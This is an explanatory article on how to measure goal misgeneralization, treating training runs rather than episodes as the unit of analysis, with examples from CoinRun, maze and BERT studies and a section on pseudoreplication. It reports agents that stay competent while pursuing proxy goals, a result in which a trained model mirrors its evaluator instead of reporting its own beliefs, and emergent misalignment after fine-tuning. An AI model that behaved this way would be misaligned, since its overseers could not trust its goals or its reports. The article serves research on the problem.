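# Training runs rather than episodes as the unit of analysis in goal misgeneralization experiments

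## What a goal misgeneralization experiment measures

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that its designers did not intend. Most experiments on it use reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) acts in an environment, often a simple video game, and an algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The failure can occur even when the reward correctly captures the intended goal, because a different goal, called a proxy goal, can earn about the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Training then does little or nothing to favour one goal over the other, and nobody sees which one the agent has learned until the situation changes.

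Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They define it as an agent earning low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be capable of the intended goal in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would produce the right behaviour. Under their definition, an agent that can no longer do the intended task at all has lost capability, even if it does other things well. Neither definition requires the agent to have desires, and to "pursue" a goal here means only to behave in a way that fits it.

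When a trained agent fails in unfamiliar surroundings, it has usually lost capability, so it gets stuck, acts at random or walks into hazards. Langosco and colleagues think goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes only accidents.

Correct feedback does not prevent goal misgeneralization if it never covers the cases where the goals differ. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* for systems trained to answer questions honestly. If a training method does not favour any fully capable agent over another, it may produce one that reproduces the evaluator's judgements instead of reporting its own beliefs, even when every evaluation in training is correct.

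### The CoinRun agent

The standard illustration is the game CoinRun, which Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each level is a short obstacle course. The agent's character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie between them, and hitting one kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

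Langosco and colleagues kept the coin next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level throughout training, then moved it to a random reachable spot for testing. In the training levels, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end require the same moves, so an agent with either goal earns full reward. In the test levels, their agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

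### From procedure to episode

An experiment of this kind runs as follows.

1. The experimenters choose a training procedure: the learning algorithm, the network, the reward, the length of training and the kinds of levels the agent will meet. In CoinRun the decisive choice is to keep the coin on the right.
2. They draw a seed, the number that fixes the random choices of one run. In the maze experiments of Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, the seed determined the network's initial weights and the levels it trained on.
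3. They train. One complete execution of the procedure is a training run, and it yields one agent.
4. They freeze the agent, so that nothing it meets in testing can change it. Shah and colleagues, who repeated the CoinRun experiment, kept the best-scoring version from each run. A selection rule like that is part of the procedure, because a different rule could hand over a different agent.
5. They draw test levels that played no part in training and in which the two goals come apart.
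6. They let the agent play. One attempt at one level is an episode.
7. They score each episode. In CoinRun it counts as intended if the agent gets the coin, as proxy if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, and as incompetent if the agent dies or gets stuck before doing either.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally defines levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible return under the intended goal by more than some constant C. Return is the total reward collected, with later rewards discounted. Because only one such policy has to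 fall short, a given proxy-pursuing agent may not lose reward in a distinguishing level. Level generators are also imprecise. In the paper's mazes, where a mouse looks for cheese, random walls sometimes make the cheese unreachable, so the level cannot test which goal the agent pursues.

The seven steps leave the data in four layers.

| Layer | In CoinRun | What chance decides |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Algorithm, network and reward, with the coin always on the right | Nothing: the experimenters set it |
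| Run | One seed, one finished agent | Initial weights, training levels, the actions tried in training |
| Level | One generated course | Layout, obstacles, position of the coin |
| Episode | One attempt at that course | The actions the frozen agent samples as it plays |

CoinRun generates each level deterministically from its own seed, so an experimenter can test two agents on exactly the same level. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out mazes. If each agent plays each level only once, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of the level from variation between episodes on that level. A surprising result might come from the level itself or from an unlucky sequence of actions.

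The run layer matters most because an agent acquires its goal during training. Shah and colleagues write that when two learned functions fit the training data equally well, which one emerges depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on random effects such as the initial weights. The biases belong to the training procedure and are the same for every run, but the random effects change with each seed. Both have already shaped the agent by the time testing starts, so further episodes only show more precisely what one run produced.

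Most proposed remedies change how the agent is trained, so they affect the test episodes only by producing a new agent. Langosco and colleagues varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed how the algorithm picks training levels, favouring those where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable return. They also mention a remedy that works on the finished agent, letting it ask an expert for the right action in unfamiliar situations. The same frozen agent can then play with and without this help.

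A training run takes far more compute than a test episode, which encourages researchers to use many episodes and few runs. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on a GPU. The same number of steps would be enough for 200,000 test episodes of the maximum length.

### Two rates behind one percentage

Suppose ten runs of a training procedure produce ten agents, each agent plays 1,000 distinguishing levels, and 8,000 of the 10,000 episodes end in proxy behaviour. The natural summary, "80% proxy behaviour", would be the same whether every agent went for the proxy in 800 of its 1,000 episodes or eight agents always went for it and two never did.

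An agent's proxy-choice rate is the share of its test episodes in which it pursues the proxy goal. A training procedure's proxy-adoption rate is the share of its runs that produce an agent pursuing the proxy goal. If pᵢ is the proxy-choice rate of the agent from run i, the headline figure is the average of the pᵢ, provided every agent is tested on the same number of episodes. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which pᵢ exceeds some cut-off.

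With a cut-off of one half, the adoption rate is 100% if every agent errs 80% of the time, and 80% if four agents in five always err. The cut-off hardly matters for agents that always or never err, but it matters a good deal for agents in the middle. Raising it to 90% reduces the adoption rate in the first case from 100% to zero, with no change in any agent. A study that reports an adoption rate should therefore state its cut-off, and preferably each agent's error rate as well.

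A developer would need to respond differently to the two procedures. If all agents err 80% of the time, retraining with a new seed won't help. If one agent in five is sound, retraining a few times will probably produce a sound one, and a short test on distinguishing levels is enough to identify it. The split case is plausible, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference.

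With a single trained agent, the experimenters would measure 80% from the uniform procedure and either 100% or 0% from the split one. Extra episodes would make that figure more precise but would not show how an agent trained with another seed would behave. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 different sequences of maze tasks. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, 100 episodes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. This measures each agent's preferences carefully, but they used only one seed per sequence, so the results don't show how often a particular sequence would produce a particular preference. They acknowledge this and argue that symmetries among the many sequences serve a similar purpose to extra seeds.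 That is reasonable for the broad patterns they were studying, but it does not provide an adoption rate for any one sequence.

### Competence filters

Both rates depend on distinguishing proxy pursuit from mere failure. An agent can miss the coin because it died, so a scoring rule that counts every missed coin as proxy behaviour would attribute some failures of skill to a wrong goal.

The opposite mistake, reading a loss of capability as an improvement in the agent's goal, is easier to overlook. For example, an agent might play 100 levels, reaching the end in 60, getting the coin in 20 and dying in 20. After a change to the training procedure, a new agent might reach the end in 30, get the coin in 10 and die in 60. Proxy behaviour has halved as a share of all episodes, but among the episodes the agent survived, it is 75% both times. The change has made the agent worse at the game without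 improving its goal. Excluding the failed episodes can still mislead, because the two agents may survive on different levels, the second perhaps only on easy ones. It is safer to report all three counts.

Studies check competence in several ways. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on the training distribution, where the coin is usually at the end, and counted proxy behaviour on the shifted levels. The training counts show that the agent learned to play, but not how often it dies or gets stuck once the coin has moved. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed that their agents earned high return on non-distinguishing levels, then rescored the distinguishing levels as if the proxy goal had been the real one. Low return on the intended goal and high return on the proxy are good evidence that an agent is competent but pursuing the wrong goal, since an agent that had broken down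 would score badly on both.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured competence by average episode length, which does not depend on which object the agent reached. In their small mazes, a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a randomly acting one took about 96. They note that the average can mislead, because an agent that does well on most levels but gets stuck on the rest can have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4. This happened rarely in their experiments. For such an agent, excluding whole runs is too coarse, and the failures have to be excluded level by level.

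Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a goal-directed agent or an undirected mechanism better explains the observed movements. It worked in a small grid world, but they concede that the computation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so in practice researchers use outcomes instead.

### Baselines for accidental contact

An episode's outcome can be misleading about the agent's goal even when the agent is fully competent. A CoinRun agent heading for the right-hand end will often run into a coin in its path, and the episode then counts as intended behavior.

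In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They trained an agent with the coin always on the right, then tested it on levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, compared with 55.50% for a trivial policy that picks at random among moves to the right, with and without a jump. The agent's score is therefore weak evidence that it had learned the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues, who were presenting a remedy of their own, suggest that its small advantage came from being better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level they watched, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

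An agent that gets the coin by accident in 59% of levels can have a measured proxy-choice rate of at most 41%. With a cut-off of one half, an experimenter would record that agent as free of the proxy goal even if it only ran to the right, and the proxy-adoption rate would be too low. The cut-off has to account for how often an agent that ignores the coin would touch it anyway.

A random right-moving policy gives a rough estimate of that figure, because it dies in places where a trained agent would survive and so has fewer chances to reach the coin by accident. A better baseline uses the trained agent with the coin hidden. Shah and colleagues tried this when they repeated CoinRun, and the agent earned nearly the same reward with the coin invisible as with it visible, which is strong evidence that its successes were accidents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents heading for a visible object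 in their mazes stepped on an invisible one about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated an 80% preference for an object as a full preference. These baselines depend on the level layout and the scoring, so they do not carry over between studies. Armstrong and colleagues note that their CoinRun score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues reported, and that the earlier study used a different baseline.

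Experimenters need to set the ceiling of the scale as carefully as the floor. Some of the test mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated have no solution, so even an agent with the right goal cannot reach a perfect score. They used the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the highest return to expect. Given both a floor and a ceiling, an experimenter can rescale the raw score as (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Shah and colleagues do this in a tree-chopping game, where 0 matches a random policy and 1 matches a policy that chops every tree as fast as it can.

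## Evidence that the learned goal varies between training runs

A few agents can represent a training procedure only if the procedure produces similar agents every time. The most direct check is to repeat one procedure many times, changing only the seed, and give every agent the same test. Ramanauskas and Şimşek did this with a maze task, training more than 1,000 agents and testing them over more than 10 million episodes.

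### A hundred agents from one procedure

A follow-up study started from an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test mazes instead contained a red line, which kept the target's shape, and a yellow gem, which kept its colour. The agent reliably went for the gem in several runs with different seeds, which makes the gem the proxy if the designers wanted a line.

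Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a flaw in this set-up. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. An agent that can't see the red line will look like one that prefers the gem. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow. The researchers therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares. They removed dead ends, where one object can block the way to the other, and let either object end the episode. A training run then took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, which made hundreds of runs practical.

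In one experiment, 100 agents were each trained for 10 million steps to reach a yellow line. The seed set both the initial weights and the training levels, so the results can't show which of the two caused the differences between agents. All the agents played the same 1,000 test levels. With that many episodes, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so luck within the test can't explain large differences between agents.

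When 100 agents chose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference but were still competent at reaching an object. The effect of the seed was clearer when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one and retested the same agents. Many then preferred the line, others still preferred the gem, and most stayed competent. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence.

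The agents were frozen, so they must already have differed during the red-line test, though the test mostly did not show it. Agreement between seeds on one kind of distinguishing level is therefore weak evidence that the runs learned the same goal.

### Colour channels as an explanation

The network receives the image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line using either the red grid or the green one and get the same training reward.

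Whether an agent relies on the red grid or the green grid matters once the objects change. A green line has a value of zero in the red grid, but the yellow gem is still bright there, so an agent that relies on red should go for the gem. Both objects are bright in the green grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the agents that went for the line were the ones relying on green.

By the same reasoning, the agents should have split over the red line too. The researchers suspected that they did not because of the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, and the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference.

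If this explanation is right, an agent that picks a green line over a red line probably relies on the green channel, where a red line on black is invisible, so it should also pick a yellow gem over a red line. The researchers used a linear regression to predict each agent's preference for the gem from its preference for green over red. The R² was 0.56, meaning that the prediction accounted for a little over half of the variation between agents. They had expected a tighter fit. One exception was Agent-8894 (each agent is named after its seed), which preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

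Another of their experiments fits the explanation less well. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel carries any signal, and expected no goal misgeneralization. When they tested these agents with a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split roughly evenly between the two. They say they can't explain this, so the cause of the variation between seeds is less well established than the variation itself.

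### One unusual agent in 512

In their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so an agent has more ways to solve the task. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair, and recorded its preference and average episode length for each pair.

Agent-439 was the only agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Other agents were odd in different ways. Agent-2875, for example, did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour.

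A strong preference over 1,000 levels can't be sampling noise, so Agent-439 did behave differently from the rest. How common such agents are is less clear. The researchers found it by sorting and clustering 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, and a search that wide will usually turn up some extreme case. A single case also gives only a rough estimate of the true frequency, though a study with ten runs would almost certainly have missed it. The researchers also caution that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, so the colour-channel effect and the frequency of outliers may not carry over to richer environments.

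### Underspecification

The maze results are an example of underspecification, where the training task doesn't contain enough information to pick out one solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors (trained models) that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Ordinary training and validation depend only on expected error on that distribution, so when many functions have close to the minimum error, the procedure's built-in biases and chance determine which one a run learns.

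D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which the training data favour the wrong feature. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks, because surgeons had marked the lesions that doctors judged cancerous. The marks helped to predict the label in the training data, so the best-scoring predictor would use them, and retraining with a new seed would give the same defect. Under underspecification, identically trained models can have different defects, so retraining can help to show which kind of failure has occurred.

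Underspecification makes variation between runs possible but doesn't guarantee it. When several goals fit the training data equally well, the training procedure may still be biased towards one of them. If that bias is strong, every run may adopt the same goal even though the reward never favoured it, and the red-line test came close to this result. The amount of variation therefore depends on how strong the bias is.

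To measure the variation in image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard network, ResNet-50, 50 times on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger model already trained on a much bigger collection, 30 times. They tested all the models on ordinary photos, on artificially corrupted ones and on ObjectNet, a set of photos showing familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

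| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photos | 75.9% (0.1 points) | 86.2% (0.1 points) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4 points) | 55.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8 points) | 46.2% (1.9 points) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7 points) | 51.5% (0.8 points) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3 points) | 72.3% (0.2 points) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2 points) | 52.0% (0.5 points) |

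For ResNet-50, the spread between runs was about 24 times as large on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as large on ObjectNet. For BiT, the spread was widest on photos with altered contrast. Unfamiliar test data can therefore reveal differences between seeds, but the size of those differences depends on both the test and the model. A run's accuracy on ordinary photos was also a very weak predictor of its accuracy on corrupted ones.

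D'Amour and colleagues found a similar result in language models. They built 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, using different seeds in both pretraining and fine-tuning. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at working out which noun a pronoun referred to. They then measured how strongly each model linked professions with a gender, and compared this with the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with almost identical accuracy relied on gender to quite different degrees.

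McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, had already found a larger effect with a simpler design. They fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the added classifier and the order of the training examples. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

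They then tested the models on HANS, which contains sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give the wrong answer. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. This fails when the subject and object swap places, because "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across models. On passive sentences, where the same shortcut also fails, no model got more than 4% right.

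The shortcut appeared in nearly all runs for passives, but its strength for swapped subjects and objects varied widely between runs. Results were fairly consistent across runs in five of the six main categories of HANS. McCoy and colleagues think the variation probably arises because many solutions are equally easy for training to reach, so which one a run settles on is essentially arbitrary. They suggest reducing it by using models with stronger built-in biases or training data that cover more kinds of sentence.

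### Outcomes that fall into two clusters

Runs can differ by degree or fall into separate groups. The BERT scores on swapped subjects and objects seem to differ by degree. They had a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points, while the standard deviation would have been about 30 points if every model had scored either 0% or 66% with the same mean. For results like these, an adoption rate would depend heavily on the cut-off.

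Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found cases where runs do form separate groups, though they studied capabilities rather than goals. They explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. Training runs at the same model size can either acquire an ability or fail to, and the odds change gradually as size increases. A researcher who trains one model per size sees a sudden jump when the run at one size fails and the run at the next happens to succeed.

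The first tests used small models and artificial tasks, with 200 seeds per model size for addition and 250 for counting. In the addition task, models trained on examples up to length 35 were tested at length 40. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated separate runs with Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They used 80 random seeds per mixture, but only 20 for some results on the larger of their two models.

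With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they failed to handle the multiple-choice format. With 10%, some copies scored near zero, while others reached at least the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around the guessing level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so consistently at 10%. The low-scoring copies lack a skill, so they are not comparable to competent agents with the wrong goal.

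A split like this could be an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong, so Zhao and colleagues also measured the models' loss, a continuous score based on the probability a model gives to the correct answer. The clusters remained, and the researchers confirmed them with Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the observed distribution and the best-fitting distribution with a single peak. The p-value was below 0.001 for the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions. The training loss of the same kind of models had one smooth peak across 80 seeds, so ordinary training noise doesn't account for the clusters.

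Their grammar experiment comes closer to goal misgeneralization. Small models learned to turn statements into questions, and every question in the training data fitted both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main auxiliary. The rules produce different questions from a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the correct question begins with "Does". On such test sentences, a model scores 100% if it moves the main auxiliary and 0% if it moves the first.

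The training data also contained statements for the model to copy, and the researchers varied the share of these whose structure encourages the correct rule. When that share was 90%, most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%, so each group had learned a different rule and applied it consistently. Three-layer models formed a single group around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. The experiment shows that identical training procedures can produce opposite solutions when the training data is ambiguous. It doesn't show how often agents split over goals, because it tested grammatical rules in a text predictor.

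Clustering also means that an average depends on how many runs fall in each cluster. Increasing the share of helpful sentences raised the probability that a run would learn the correct rule, but individual runs could still learn either rule. If a remedy for goal misgeneralization works in the same way, the average proxy-choice rate can fall even though the agents that still learn the proxy follow it as consistently as before. In an arm of three runs, one run moving to the other cluster would shift the average by a third of the distance between the clusters.

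### Evidence that runs can differ little

Many of the maze agents had no firm goal that the seed could have determined. Some showed no preference between the red line and the yellow gem, and many of those trained on black backgrounds had only weak preferences between red and green lines. In the 512-run experiment, Agent-2505 was highly capable in every test but had no colour preference in any. If every run produced an agent that picked each object half the time, choices would vary from episode to episode, but hardly any of the variance would lie between runs, so the intraclass correlation would be close to zero.

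Some apparent differences between runs are also noise from the test. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points in test accuracy. But when Jordan split the test photos into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

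Jordan also derived an estimate of the variance that would remain with unlimited test data:

true variance between runs ≈ n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ]

Here n is the number of test photos, V is the variance between runs in measured accuracy, and vᵢ is the variance between runs in whether they classify photo i correctly. The sum gives the variance to expect if errors on different photos were independent, so subtracting it leaves the part due to real differences in quality. The measured standard deviation was 0.15 points but the corrected one was only 0.033 points, so choosing the best of many seeds would be almost useless for this kind of training.

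This result is for test data that resembles the training data, whereas goal misgeneralization tests deliberately use situations that differ from training. When Jordan trained 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the corrected standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photos and 0.257 points on sketches, which is more than seven times as large but still small. Fine-tuning can also be unstable without any such shift. Over 1,000 runs each on a paraphrase task, the corrected standard deviation was 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 points for the larger one. The variation in both cases is much smaller than the differences between the maze agents, possibly because overall accuracy averages over many different images, so a run's gains on some can offset its losses on others, while the maze test repeats a single choice 1,000 times.

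Clusters may also be uncommon. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, trained image models to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical, then tested them on unfamiliar kinds of object. They used five seeds for each combination of network, pretraining and training images. They report in a footnote that one seed in five did much worse than the rest in one combination, that two in five did in another, and that they saw no such split in any other combination. A rare failure could easily not appear in five seeds, so this is only moderate evidence that the other combinations were stable. Their main results also report the median of the five seeds, which can hide one or two failures.

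Brown and Young found that an agent's training history predicts much of its behaviour in unfamiliar mazes. They built a simple model of how preferences form, with 57 fitted values shared across 298 agents, and used it to predict which of two objects an agent would favour. After fitting the model only to agents trained on a single task, they could predict the preferences of agents trained on two tasks in sequence. The model contains no information about seeds, so these predictions would be hard to make if chance mostly determined preferences. But they used only one seed per training sequence, so they couldn't measure how much chance contributed. Shape generally influenced preferences more than colour in their mazes, whereas most agents in the red-line test followed colour. A preference found in one set-up therefore may not hold in another that looks similar.

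Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for different outcomes in large language models and did not find them. Emergent misalignment is a tendency for models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data to behave badly on unrelated questions too. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with a range of learning-rate schedules (plans for how large the updates are at each stage of training), hoping that some would produce a solution that fitted the financial data equally well without the broader bad behaviour.

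Zhang and colleagues looked for runs with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They compared pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower loss and a better alignment score on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest gap in score was 16 or 17 points on the 24 test questions most commonly used in this research, but only about 1.5 to 4 points with 200 or more questions from two other sets. They conclude that they found no strong example of such a run. The training loss mostly determined how misaligned a run became.

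The result suggests that some training data push a model towards one outcome regardless of the details of training. However, the researchers varied the schedule rather than the seed, and they used only one model and one dataset. The shrinking gap also shows that noise can look like a difference between runs when a test has few questions, and that removing this noise takes more questions.

Even with the same ambiguous training data, the amount of variation can depend on the type of network. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on data that fitted two rules. Some types generalized the same way in every run, while in others some copies strongly preferred one rule and some the other. A between-run share measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another, so experimenters need to measure it for their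 own procedure and test levels. They also need a separate measurement for each arm, because an intervention can change how much runs differ as well as their average behavior.

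## Why episodes from one agent are not independent evidence

An agent's goal is already settled when testing starts, so its test episodes tend to have similar outcomes. The usual formulas for error bars and significance tests assume independent observations, so applying them to these episodes can make a result look far more certain than it is.

### Pseudoreplication

Treating episodes from one agent as independent evidence is an example of what ecologists call pseudoreplication. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the treatment has no replicates or the replicates are not independent of each other.

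In one of Hurlbert's examples, a researcher compares how fast maple leaves rot on the bottom of a lake at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and measures a month later how much has decomposed. A significance test on the 16 bags may find a real difference between the two spots, but it can't show that depth is the reason, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. In an experiment with one agent per training method, the method corresponds to the depth, the run to the spot and each episode to a bag.

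Hurlbert examined 176 ecological experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them and in 48% of those that used significance tests. Even R. A. Fisher, the founder of modern experimental design, once made this mistake when he tested for an effect of manure in a potato trial where one half of the field had manure and the other half had none.

Education researchers faced the same problem with schools. *The impact of EF Lindquist's 1940 text Statistical Analysis in Educational Research* (Klar and Donner, James Lind Library, 2004) recounts Everet Lindquist's description of a common design in which five of ten schools use one teaching method and five use another. The researchers pool the pupils' scores under each method and calculate the error as if they had picked every pupil at random. But pupils in the same school resemble each other, so the calculation seriously understates the error,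 and a difference due to chance can look significant.

Lindquist also analysed the scores of 3,646 pupils in 24 schools, first by pupil and then by school. The analysis by pupil overstated the precision of the average score by a factor of four. Lindquist concluded that the size of such a sample depends on the number of schools. Education researchers were still debating the point 40 years later.

### The experimental unit

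The experimental unit is the smallest thing to which a treatment is independently applied, and the sample size for testing the treatment is the number of those units. Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the mnemonic "sample size is where you randomise". An experimenter can assign two training runs to different training methods, but not two episodes of the same frozen agent, so the run is the unit when testing a change to the training procedure.

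Lazic and colleagues distinguish the experimental unit from the observational unit, which is whatever the researcher measures. They reviewed 200 studies in which researchers treated parent animals and measured their offspring, much as an experimenter intervenes on a training run and scores episodes. Only 22% of the studies replicated the correct unit, 46% had pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to tell.

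Using a new seed for each run does not always make the runs independent replicates. Lazic and colleagues also require that the experimenter apply the treatment to each unit separately and that the units not influence each other. In their example, mice in a cage share a water bottle, so if someone puts in twice the intended dose of a drug, the error affects every mouse in the cage. Something similar could happen if an intervention adds training levels and the experimenters generate one set of them for the whole arm. A quirk in that set would affect every run in the arm, and adding seeds would not average it out.

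Computer scientists make the same mistake with simulations. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, describes a student who simulates a million network packets in one run and reports a sample size of a million. The student has one experimental unit, observed a million times. Krishnamachari advises summarizing each run by one number and calculating the statistics from those numbers. In a goal misgeneralization experiment, that number can be the agent's proxy-choice rate.

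Extra episodes help up to a point, because they make the estimate of each agent's rate more precise. But as Hurlbert points out, extra measurements on the same units add no degrees of freedom to the test of the treatment. Degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating the error.

### How much many episodes are worth

Suppose an experimenter trains R agents with the same procedure and tests each one on m episodes, scoring an episode 1 if the agent pursues the proxy and 0 otherwise. Each run produces an agent with its own proxy-choice rate pᵢ, and these rates have variance B between runs. An agent with rate pᵢ also pursues the proxy in some episodes and not in others, so scores vary within a run. The within-run variance W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over runs. The total variance of one episode's score from a randomly chosen run is B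 + W.

Averaging an agent's m episodes divides W by m, because the luck of separate episodes tends to cancel out. It does not reduce B, because all m episodes share the same pᵢ. Averaging over R independent runs then divides both parts by R:

variance of the average = (B + W/m) / R

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between runs, so ρ = B/(B + W). Rewriting the formula in terms of ρ gives:

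variance of the average = (B + W)/(Rm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the square brackets is the variance that Rm independent episodes would give. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing the number of episodes by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally precise:

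effective sample size = Rm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

As m grows, the effective sample size approaches R/ρ but never exceeds it. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe the same limit for medical trials with a fixed number of clinics or villages. They warn that such a trial may be unable to detect its target effect, however many patients each clinic recruits. The derivation assumes that every episode uses a freshly drawn level, because levels shared by all the agents would add another source of variation.

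For example, suppose half the runs of a procedure produce agents that choose the proxy in 90% of episodes, and the other half produce agents that choose it in 10%. The average rate is 0.5 and each agent's rate is 0.4 away from it, so B = 0.4² = 0.16. Within any run, W = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total variance is 0.25 and ρ = 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The table shows how much an experimenter with five runs can reduce the standard error by adding episodes. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

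| Episodes per run | Total episodes | Effective sample size | True standard error | Standard error if episodes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 10 | 50 | 7.4 | 0.184 | 0.071 |
| 100 | 500 | 7.8 | 0.179 | 0.022 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 7.8 | 0.179 | 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 7.8 | 0.179 | 0.002 |

The 5,000 episodes from five runs of 1,000 each carry about as much information as 7.8 independent observations, so the naive standard error is about 25 times too small. The effective sample size can exceed the number of runs because an independent observation here means one episode from a newly trained agent, and a run's well-measured proxy-choice rate carries slightly more information than one such episode.

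Almost all the benefit of extra episodes comes from the first ten or so. If the experimenter spread the same 5,000 episodes over 50 runs, with 100 episodes each, the standard error would fall to 0.057.

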